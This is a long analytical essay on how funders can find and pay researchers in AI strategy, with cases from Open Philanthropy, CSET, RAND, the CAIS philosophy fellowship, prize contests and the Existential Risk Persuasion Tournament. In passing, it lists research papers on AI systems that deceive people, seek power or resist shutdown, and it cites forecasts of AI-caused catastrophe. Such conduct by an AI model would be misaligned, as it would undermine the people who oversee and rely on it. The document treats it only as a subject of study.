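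He estimated that there were a few thousand longtermists. The effective altruism movement had roughly 6,500 active members, and about 40 per cent of effective altruists in a 2019 survey put the long-term future first, which gives about 2,600 people. For comparison, he noted that the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarians.

By 2021 the field still did not have the clear questions that the S-curve predicts. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very little, not even on whether slower progress in AI would reduce the risk. He suspected that there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because there were now more veterans. Either the field was still on the flat part of the curve, or the curve is the wrong model for it.

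Muehlhauser's three problems make each other worse. If a foundation had clear goals, it could fund anyone who pursued them effectively, longtermist or not. When its goals are unclear, it needs researchers who can choose their own questions with its aims in mind, and there are very few of those. A political scientist asked to study arms races, for example, may sensibly concentrate on the common kind that has left plenty of data, while the foundation wants to know about a rare kind that could kill everyone. Most of the foundation's AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not longtermists, but good grants of that sort were also hard to find.

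His position in 2021 is close to what he wrote in April 2013, and to Christiano's position, but far from his reply to Christiano that summer. The difference doesn't show that his summer list was wrong, because by 2021 funders had paid for several of the things on it, and he had far more money to give out than MIRI had ever raised from its donors.

Muehlhauser also applied a stricter test. Open Philanthropy recommended only grants above some threshold of expected good per dollar, and otherwise preferred to spend the money on another cause or save it. Shulman had asked for this kind of comparison in 2013. So when Muehlhauser wrote that good grants were scarce, he meant that few possible grants met this threshold, though plenty of applicants could presumably have spent the money.

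The research since 2015 that Muehlhauser had found especially informative also bears on Flynn's argument. It includes Hanson's *The Age of Em*, forecasts by Open Philanthropy's own staff, OpenAI's papers on how AI systems improve with more computing power, and CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain. Hanson's book and the forecasts required disentanglement, because somebody had to work out how to approach a vague question. But OpenAI's papers are machine-learning research, and the CSET studies examine an existing industry in detail, so Flynn's reviewers were at least partly right that there were still useful concrete questions to answer. However, Muehlhauser thought recent work had added only small amounts of clarity, and that this was still far from enough to guide action.

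He recommended that anyone who wanted to try this kind of research study many relevant topics, discuss them in depth with veterans, and work in a key government or a top AI company, ideally both. His advice was close to the view of the reader who told Flynn that experience matters more than theorising. Following it would take most people years. As an alternative, he suggested answering a narrow question that a more experienced person had identified as important, even without fully understanding why. That is much faster, but it uses the experienced person's time.

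### What a fellowship buys

A funder who thinks trained people are scarce can pay to train more of them, usually through a fellowship. The organisers select fellows and pay each a stipend, typically for a few months. A mentor helps each fellow choose a question and comments on drafts. The fellow leaves with a finished piece of research and a reference from someone employers trust. This partly solves Flynn's problem, because it pays people to build the record he was looking for. It works like the essay test, except that candidates have months to do the work and a mentor to help them.

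O'Keefe's career is the kind funders hope for. He interned at GovAI in the summer of 2018, when it was still part of FHI, and joined OpenAI a year later after finishing law school. He spent four and a half years there and is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*. One summer's stipend is a small price for such a career. But he had also led effective altruism groups at Harvard, so he might well have ended up in the field without the internship.

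The same doubt applies to the statistics. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites a figure of around 80 per cent for the share of alumni from several technical and governance programmes who went on to work in AI safety. It describes a much higher figure as unlikely for fellowships as a whole, and a lower one as plausible, especially for short or remote programmes.

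Even an accurate figure would leave out how many fellows would have joined anyway. Suppose a programme spends $30,000 on each of 100 fellows and 80 join AI safety, but 50 would have joined without it. The programme has added 30 people at $100,000 each. Dividing the cost by all 80 would give $37,500, less than half the actual cost per added person. Fellows who join AI safety may well do something other than strategy research.

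Most of the training is for technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from technical research programmes in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. It puts the number of governance and policy fellowships at roughly 15 to 20, and gives a guess of mid-hundreds for their total graduates each year. Many of those graduates will want jobs in government or advocacy, so the number who go into strategy research is probably much smaller.

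### Empty places in governance fellowships

Most of the governance fellowships received many applications, yet at least a few took fewer people than they had room for. These programmes had presumably already found a stipend and a mentor for each empty place, so they turned down the next applicant because they preferred to leave the place unfilled. An employer would be making the same choice if it refused to hire its runner-up even with a donor paying for everything. This suggests a shortage of suitable people.

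But the organisers may be setting the bar too high. According to the review, even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, so some people just below the bar would have done better than some above it. A bad choice also does less harm in a fellowship than in a permanent job, because a weak fellow leaves after a few months.

In 2018, leaders of EA organisations put the value of adding someone who could get a job on an AI strategy team at a median of $1.43 million. At that value, a $30,000 place is worth filling if the applicant has a 1 in 48 chance of becoming such a person only because of the place. At $190,000, which was near the bottom of the leaders' answers, the chance has to be about 1 in 6, and organisers might reasonably reject an applicant with those odds. These sums leave out the mentor's time, which could be the largest cost.

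### Mentors

The best evidence of a mentor shortage is from technical research. Interviews with hiring managers there found that organisations had too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who could already work independently. Most fellows are still too junior to do that. Much less is public about governance and policy organisations, and the review's conclusions about them are its least certain.

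In 2023, governance teams at think tanks, charities and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, which is close to what Flynn was looking for in 2017. Funding had greatly increased over those six years, but the shortage remained. More recent, unpublished information suggests a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a home in Washington or Brussels, which limits the number of candidates however much an employer pays.

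We can roughly estimate whether mentoring is a good use of specialists' time. Suppose 400 governance fellows a year each get two hours a week from a mentor for 12 weeks. That takes 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If 20 of the fellows become strategy researchers because of the mentoring, and each stays for ten years, the field gains 200 years of work. Mentoring is then an excellent use of specialists' time, even though 19 out of 20 fellows do something else. If Flynn was right about how rare the skill is and only one fellow in 400 has it, the same five years of mentoring produces ten years of one disentangler's work. That is still a gain, but it is far smaller and arrives later.

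The new researchers would also need supervision after the fellowship. At five hours a week each, supervising 20 of them would take as much time as two and a half senior researchers working full-time.

Raising mentors' pay would mostly move specialists from research to teaching. Funders could get more from hiring non-specialist supervisors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and a political scientist or an economist can teach methods and criticise a draft. A specialist would still have to help choose the question. If this arrangement cut specialists' time per fellow from 24 hours to six, they could support four times as many fellows.

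Developing these skills takes time. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that the period of the most important decisions about AI would probably begin between 2025 and 2060, and the early end of that range has already passed. A student who started his recommended apprenticeship in 2021 could be very useful if the period begins in 2035, but would have had only five years to prepare if it began in 2026. Funders who expect the period to begin soon have less reason to pay for undergraduates' fellowships and more reason to pay experienced people in other fields to switch.

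## Hiring non-specialists at market wages

Fellowships mostly train people at the start of their careers. A quicker possibility, which Christiano mentioned in 2013, is to pay market wages to researchers from outside the effective altruism movement. They would bring ten or twenty years' knowledge of a subject and would need no prior interest in existential risk.

The argument for hiring non-specialists is that AI strategy overlaps with subjects that universities already teach. A historian can study how long countries have kept a lead in a military technology. An economist can study what happens to wages when machines do most of the work, and a lawyer can assess whether AI companies would break competition law by agreeing to slow down. A scholar of international relations can compare ways to check that a rival is keeping to an arms treaty. Thousands of people have this training, and many already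 work at central banks, consultancies, think tanks and government departments on questions that someone else chose. A funder who matches what those employers pay should therefore be able to pay such people to answer strategy questions without first persuading them to worry about AI.

### Who sets the task and judges the result

The argument depends most on the assumption that someone other than the researcher can specify the task and judge whether the answer is good.

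Suppose a specialist could answer a question in 400 hours, while an outsider would need 800 hours at $75 an hour, or $60,000. If the specialist spends 60 hours explaining the question and checking the answer, the funder saves 340 specialist hours at about $176 each, which is cheap for the time of the scarcest people in the field. But if the specialist must spend 350 hours redoing most of the reasoning to check the answer, the funder saves only 50 hours, at $1,200 each.

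Some answers are much harder to check than others. If a funder commissions a history of weapons inspections, other arms-control scholars can review it in a few days without knowing anything about AI. Nobody outside the field could review Garfinkel's missing taxonomy of AI scenarios in the same way, because its quality depends on whether it picks out the differences that matter for policy. A funder who paid only for good answers, instead of for time, would still need someone who could judge which answers are good.

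In 2021 a grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism movement, found it quite hard to get people outside the movement to do the research its members thought most useful. The grantmaker could not think of an example offhand. Most of the relevant research areas seemed to require a lot of background knowledge, but the grantmaker mainly blamed a lack of well-explained problems to give outsiders, and was enthusiastic about work that would supply more of them. If that is right, outsiders become useful once a specialist has written the question down, which is roughly what Flynn thought too.

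Some examples existed by then, such as the CSET studies of the semiconductor supply chain that Muehlhauser had found informative. CSET had hired much of its founding team from government and universities. Other experts know the chip industry well, and readers can check claims about who makes which machine.

### Whether the best people have a price

A sceptic on the movement's forum accepted that higher pay attracts more people but doubted that it could easily buy the most talented ones. The sceptic gave the example of two traders at rival firms, one of whom thinks twice as fast as the other. The faster trader always reaches the best opportunities first and takes the whole profit, so if some opportunities are ten times as profitable as others, that trader could be worth ten times as much. A firm can't make up the difference by hiring two slower traders. Two people also produce less than twice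 the work of one, because they have to coordinate and be managed.

Hedge funds and technology companies already compete to hire such people. The sceptic expected friends who might go into trading to earn at least $1 million a year, and thought many leading researchers on the long-term future could earn something similar. At that salary, $10 billion pays for 10,000 years of work, or 250 careers of 40 years. Some people would not move for any sum because they already do work they love. Hiring an altruist at half pay also saves less than it seems to, since someone willing to give up half their salary might otherwise have donated it. The sceptic admitted this last point is only partly right, because many people would accept a larger pay cut for work they value than they would ever donate.

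The $1 million price applies to people who could succeed in finance. Other employers usually pay historians a small fraction of that. At $150,000 a year for salary and overheads, $10 billion buys about 67,000 years of work, or almost 1,700 careers. The sceptic's arithmetic therefore casts doubt on whether money can hire many more researchers like Bostrom, but gives little reason to doubt that it can hire arms-control scholars.

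Whether several ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one depends on how their results combine. In data collection, results add up, so two people who each find 50 records are as good as one who finds 100. On a conceptual problem, only the best answer counts. If an exceptional researcher has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem and an ordinary one has a 2 per cent chance, 35 ordinary researchers working independently have about the same chance together as the exceptional one. At $150,000 each, the 35 cost $5.25 million a year, and somebody has to read 35 answers to find the good one. If ordinary researchers have no chance of solving the problem, hiring more of them does not help.

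A leader of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, offered it as a counterexample to the sceptic. The leader said it had used money to hire many researchers on long-term risks, some of whom would not otherwise have worked in the area, and could hire many more with more funding. A grantmaker who had recommended funding it several times was not yet convinced. He knew of no useful research from the recent hires and thought they had come from the movement's existing pool of candidates. It was too early to judge their research, since many of them had been there for only a couple of months. An employee responded to the point about the candidate pool, saying that their own involvement before applying in 2018 had been limited to subscribing to the movement's newsletter and giving money to charities that GiveWell recommended. People with so little involvement are much easier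 to find than committed specialists, although an economist who has never heard of the movement is a harder case.

### Whether high pay attracts the wrong people

Other critics worry that well-paid recruits won't share the aim. The forum sceptic imagined funding somebody to study how the immune system evolved, as a way of preventing pandemics. A researcher who wanted to prevent pandemics would switch to other work if this turned out not to help, but one who just enjoyed the subject might carry on, and a funder who doesn't understand immunology might never notice. Another writer on the forum, worried about salaries above $150,000 or 120 per cent of the market rate, thought less committed researchers would drift towards whichever questions they found most stimulating.

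This objection is serious in strategy research because researchers make many small choices about what to study that no manager sees. It matters less when the task is clearly defined. For example, a lawyer can write a good opinion on competition law without caring about extinction.

Low pay is also a crude test of commitment. One reader pointed to a study of the general public that found a correlation of about 0.24 between willingness to give resources to others and willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping, so each trait accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. A critic of the study replied that 0.24 is a decent size for personality research, that the choice of survey questions could have distorted it in either direction, and that a similar measure of altruism gave 0.39. Even that accounts for only 15 per cent. An employer who wants people who will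 drop a useless project can learn more by asking candidates about projects they have dropped.

Low pay excludes good people for reasons unrelated to their motives. Someone with large student loans or an ageing parent to support may be unable to accept 60 per cent of a market salary, however much they believe in the work. *Considerations on Compensation*, a post by a software engineer who gives to MIRI, adds people who have children, want to buy a house near the office, or fear that a few years at a small charity would make it hard to return to industry. The post also predicts that a competitive salary would attract attention from engineers who had never heard of the movement, and that some of them would come to agree with its aims. Higher pay would not win over people who already knew the arguments and rejected them.

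These differences between people may explain why employers disagree so much about whether higher pay attracts candidates. Many in the movement believe that raises below the market rate have little effect, since committed candidates treat 60 per cent of that rate much like 90 per cent. Suppose ten committed people would take a job at any salary of $60,000 or more, and forty others would take it only at the market wage of $100,000. An employer who raises its offer from $60,000 to $90,000 gets no new candidates and may conclude that supply is inelastic. Another $10,000 would give it fifty candidates instead of ten. Raises that stop short of the market wage are therefore a poor test of Christiano's suggestion to pay the full market wage.

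One employer in the movement said that it generally offered more when it thought this would secure someone, and that raising salaries further across the board would therefore bring little benefit for the cost. This is a fair answer about candidates who have reached the final round, but it doesn't cover people who saw the advertised salary and never applied, whom an employer can't easily count.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

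Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* found that even a small change of topic is expensive, and it also estimates the cost. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose data he used, lets most scientists propose their own projects. It also invites proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2–3 million for each competition. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) explains how he used scientists' decisions about entering these competitions to estimate what changing topics costs them.

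He measured how similar each scientist's past work was to the aims of each competition. According to ACSH, an American science and health writing group, he did this by comparing the wording of the scientist's earlier abstracts with that of the call. He then looked at who applied. The extra money needed to draw scientists into a competition far from their own work shows roughly how much they dislike the change. The statistical model also accounted for how many rivals a scientist expected, since more rivals mean a lower chance of winning. One extra rival put applicants off about as much as an $80,000 cut in the award.

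Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for a 30 per cent change in their research. In his 2018 working paper, he estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which he considered qualitatively small, would cost an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. The two figures agree if the grant lasts about four years. ACSH's example of a change this size is a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and methods.

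The similarity of scientists' work to a funding competition's topic had much more effect than money on whether they applied. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. A funder therefore gets far more applicants by finding people whose work is already close to the question than by raising the award.

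Myers also examined whether the winners changed what they did. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The $4 million figure is a poor guide to the cost of hiring an AI strategist. At that price, CSET's first grant of $55 million would have paid for only about 14 people. But an NIH grant pays for assistants, animals and equipment, and the scientist can't keep the money. Most applicants would also have had a job without the grant. A political scientist needs a salary and perhaps a research assistant, so a few hundred thousand dollars a year might compensate for a much larger change of topic. However, moving from trade policy to the risk of an AI takeover is a far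 larger change than moving from one virus to another.

Funders who commission research from established academics also risk paying for the work those academics already do, described in new terms. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023), which compares European and American health programmes, found that strategic funding had a clear effect on which projects won money but a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. An economist could similarly win a grant with a proposal about AI and existential risk, then write much the same paper on automation as before.

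Myers was surprised that he knew of no grant meant simply to help scientists change their laboratories' focus. Funders almost always want papers from the start, which makes switching riskier for someone who needs a year to read. Paying an economist to learn about AI for a year would cost perhaps $150,000, without committing the funder beyond that year.

### CSET

Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET was the largest early attempt to hire experienced people from other fields. In January 2019 the foundation recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that advises policymakers on security and new technology. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million.

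Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists much of the founding team. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, then run science analytics for a large philanthropic organisation. Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning in the office of the US Secretary of Defense. Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown academic who had written a book on cybersecurity. James Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court.

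Open Philanthropy could fund people at CSET whose values it did not know because it trusted the leaders who would choose their projects. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He had also worked for years in global health and co-founded the charity New Harvest, and the foundation believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Helen Toner, who ran strategy and plans, had been an analyst at the foundation.

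The foundation said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Murdick had succeeded him by the time the foundation enlarged the grant in 2021, so it evidently thought CSET could do without Matheny.

CSET had used its funding to hire researchers. It reported in 2021 that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Spread over 2019 to 2025, the $102 million comes to roughly $300,000 a year for each of 50 employees, covering salaries and all other expenses. Former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The White House and a national commission on AI had cited CSET's research, although Matheny had been a member of that commission.

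Strategy research about existential risk seems to be a small part of CSET's work. CSET (2026) organises its research into military and security applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, data, governance, other countries' technology policies, and the workforce. Its main highlights for 2025 include a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which shows who was selling AI to the army. CSET also held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, one of the central questions in AI strategy. Participants disagreed strongly, and the organisers did disentanglement research by looking for unexpected agreement, clarifying where people differed and working out which data would help. CSET planned more work on the most advanced AI in 2026.

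The foundation had asked only that policymakers get good advice about AI over many years. It worried that they concentrated on staying ahead in technology and neglected accidents and arms races. It also warned that the grant might be premature because people understood the risks of advanced AI so poorly. Despite this concern, which is close to Flynn's, the foundation gave $55 million.

A funder who wants more control over a think tank may get less useful advice from it. Murdick praised the grant because it let experts shape the agenda without being tied to short-term results. Someone familiar with Washington think tanks warned on the movement's forum that reputable ones dislike appearing to be for sale, and that many would turn away a researcher who came with a funder's instructions on what to write. Officials trust CSET partly because nobody tells it what to conclude, but for the same reason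 a donor can't simply order a study of AI takeover.

This independence doesn't always hurt strategy research. Muehlhauser, for example, found the semiconductor studies especially useful, though he wasn't a neutral judge because he had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. Still, the studies helped at least one person who had spent years on strategy, and people with ordinary policy careers could do the work.

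### RAND

Matheny later served in the White House and then became president of RAND, a large American research institute that had studied military strategy since the 1940s. After he joined, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in 2023 to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and $10.5 million that October for these, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. It gave another $2.5 million in April 2024, $6 million that August for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and $2.5 million in May 2025. These five gifts total $27 million, not counting further support in July 2024.

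In each of the five cases the foundation let Matheny decide how to spend the money. This is an extreme solution to the problem of who sets the task, because the funder judges only one person, who then judges everybody else. It takes very little of the funder's time, and an institute that already employs economists, engineers and political scientists can move some of them to a new topic without a public hiring round. But the arrangement works only as well as the person in charge, and a foundation would trust few people with $27 million and no fixed plan.

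The gifts paid for programmes, so we can't tell from them how many people RAND hired or how many of those were new to AI. RAND's recent output is easier to judge. The page for its Center on AI, Security, and Technology features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for artificial superintelligence, along with a wargame about a US-China conflict, a comparison of how well the two countries spread new technology, and an interview on biosecurity.

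The superintelligence paper is AI strategy research, and RAND has the standing in Washington to get it read. It examines how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage and cope with deep uncertainty. Someone mainly concerned with human survival might start with a different question, since seeking an advantage could speed up a race that endangers everybody. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it warned that the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could increase the worst risks. An institute that serves American policymakers will tend to study the questions they want answered, whoever funds the research.

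### Government institutes

Governments can also hire outsiders, and they have more money than any charity. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the team that became its AI Security Institute. The institute recruited machine-learning researchers, some from leading AI companies, which is good evidence that a government can attract technical experts. But it mainly does technical safety research, testing AI models for dangerous abilities and studying how to make them safer. The test results help with strategy, because a government that wants to regulate dangerous models has to know which ones are dangerous, but someone still has to work out what the rules should be.

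The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had more trouble with pay. In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that recruiting people into government is hard, and harder for experts who test AI models because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He thought CAISI needed more money to bring in talented people temporarily. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI had received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million.

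The market rate for people who can test advanced AI models depends on what AI companies offer, and these companies can outbid nearly any government or charity. AI companies have much less use for historians of arms control. Funders can therefore hire more strategy researchers for the same money in subjects that AI companies rarely recruit from.

### A fellowship for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American charity, tried paying academics to do the conceptual work that Flynn thought was hard to buy. Flynn had named analytic philosophy as the discipline closest to disentanglement, and CAIS also chose philosophers. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* explains that conceptual safety researchers have to work on hard-to-define problems, and that philosophers specialise in these.

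The pay was good by academic standards. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered each fellow a $60,000 grant, student fees and help with housing for work from January to August 2023. The grant was equivalent to more than $100,000 a year, several times what most doctoral students live on. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* reports that a dozen academic philosophers took part for seven months.

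Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records a grant of $1.43 million for the fellowship, a technical workshop and competition prizes. Twelve fellows received $60,000 each, a total of $720,000, or about half the grant. Even if the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, each philosopher would have cost about $119,000.

The fellows produced a lot in a short time. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists eighteen original papers, along with workshops and a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Each paper cost at most about $80,000. The special issue is weaker evidence of quality than it might seem, because one of the fellows edited it with Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. But other journals accepted some of the fellows' papers within the year, including the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

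Of the 13 research papers that CAIS had announced by October 2023, between two and four are on AI strategy, judging roughly by their titles. The clearest cases are both by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, who argue in one that AI agents built from language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, and consider in the other whether the future will contain one dominant AI or several. The borderline cases are J. Dmitri Gallow's paper on whether AIs with very different goals would all seek power, and a survey of deception by AI systems that Goldstein wrote with Peter Park and others. Most of the rest are on conceptual questions in technical safety: how to design AIs that accept being shut down, how to interpret what happens inside them, or which ethical rules would make them safe.

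Gallow's question is an example of what a philosopher can add. Many arguments for existential risk assume that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to acquire power, and someone trained in decision theory can examine that assumption without knowing much about government or machine learning. Other philosophers can check the reasoning. But a funder still needs someone who knows that the assumption matters to AI strategy. CAIS provided that knowledge by selecting the fellows, bringing in speakers from AI laboratories and suggesting which parts of the literature were unclear.

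The programme doesn't show that any philosopher would do as well. CAIS chose the fellows from people who wanted to spend seven months on AI safety, and some, such as the former FHI researcher Robert Long, already knew the subject. A count of papers also doesn't measure how many of them changed a strategist's mind. Myers's scientists drifted back to their old topics four to five years after winning a grant. The fellowship ended in August 2023, so nobody can make the same comparison for the philosophers until 2027 or 2028.

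## Prizes and forecasting tournaments open to outsiders

A funder who offers a prize can choose whom to reward after seeing the work, whereas CAIS had to choose its philosophers before they had written any of the papers it was paying for. *Rising to the challenge*, a report on prizes in development aid, points out that the funder need not know beforehand who is likely to succeed, and pays no prize money until someone does. Prizes should therefore appeal to anyone who agrees with Flynn that good strategists are almost impossible to spot in advance.

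Entrants bear the risk instead of the funder. Someone who would do a month's work for $10,000 in wages needs a $200,000 prize if the chance of winning is 1 in 20, and a larger one if they dislike risk.

The funder must also be able to recognise good work. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* recommends prizes for problems with a clear goal but no obvious source of solutions. Its example is the $10 million Ansari X Prize for the first successful private crewed space launch, where anyone could tell whether a team had won. Strategy research rarely has such a clear test of success.

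### The Future Fund's $1.5 million offer

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published the probabilities behind its spending on AI in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved any of these probabilities as far as a set threshold. The probabilities concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any human job cheaply.

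| Proposition | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Moving either of the first two below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent would earn $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions, and said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have qualified. Bostrom had spent years on the book, far longer than the three months entrants had.

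The fund wanted to find out whether prizes were a good way to spend large sums, and to test a common claim that experts could easily explain what was wrong with worries about AI but couldn't be bothered to. Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore planned a separate jury of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who could recommend prizes for entries that it had passed over. But it did not plan to read every entry, and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones, which put unknown outsiders at a disadvantage.

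The test never took place because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. One entrant, Arel, had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned to spend five more (*Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, 2022).

### Open Philanthropy's 135 essays

Open Philanthropy announced a smaller contest, partly so that this work would not be wasted. The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered six prizes, worth $225,000 in total, for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Under the published rules, two-thirds of the judging depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts. The judges were anonymous staff members whose estimates for the second question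 already ranged from about 5 to 50 per cent.

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries. The prize money averaged $1,667 per entry, though 129 entries won nothing. If the average entry took 80 hours, the contest produced about six years of full-time work at an average of $21 an hour, a rate at which few employers could hire researchers.

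It is less clear what the foundation learned. Schukraft wrote in the discussion that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", which is disappointing by the contest's main criterion. The judges also rewarded some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel choosing different winners.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about the winners too. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, which should raise interest rates. One reader thought it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting AGI. Another suggested that news of transformative AI could lower interest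 rates by making people more eager to invest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had published a rebuttal and regretted not entering it in the contest. He also complained that outsiders could not tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

A third-prize essay by Alex Bates shows how hard such work is to judge. It split an AI catastrophe into stages and combined different people's probabilities for each. Much of the discussion was about how it averaged them, but Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, thought the main fault was that it treated the answers at different stages as independent. Suppose one person gives 90 per cent for each of two stages and another gives 10 per cent for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81 and 1 per cent, which average 41 per cent. If the calculation also pairs one person's first answer with the other's second, the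 average falls to 25 per cent. A judge has to notice this problem before deciding whether to give the essay's conclusion any weight.

A contest can still be useful for finding people. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for essays in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* and said he wanted to hire a research collaborator. His contest is similar to the essay test a reader suggested to Flynn, except that most of the candidates are not paid.

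### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Open Philanthropy called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) the best recent challenge to its views on AI and gave it a separate $75,000 award, although the tournament had not been entered in its contest. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

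Ezra Karger, who helped to run it, described the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Participants made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, then revised their forecasts.
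3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and participants debated and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

A forecasting tournament cannot pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. The XPT paid for accuracy on questions with early answers, and for written arguments that persuaded others or improved their forecasts. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. This encourages careful thought about questions nobody can yet answer, but it may also reward knowing one's colleagues. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other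 superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
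| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |

Even after months of debate, the experts' estimated probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

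The debate had weaknesses. A reader commenting on the announcement put the dropout rates at 19 per cent for superforecasters and 51 per cent for experts. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten most of their reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the 59 questions had spread the arguments too thinly. He would have concentrated on a few questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

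### Whether superforecasters can replace specialists

Waiting until 2100 would barely settle which group was right about extinction. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of surviving AI until then, and the experts gave it 97 per cent. If humanity does survive, someone who today thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should then be only about 51 per cent confident in the superforecasters.

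It is also unclear how specialised the experts were. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them. AI Impacts, by contrast, had found the same median risk among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject.

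Outsiders had help from the organisers and research assistants. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long, because earlier forecasts had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Afterwards, research assistants had to summarise millions of words of argument.

Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. A funder deciding which risk the next researcher should work on would therefore have got the same answer from either group, but one deciding how much economic growth to give up for safety would not.

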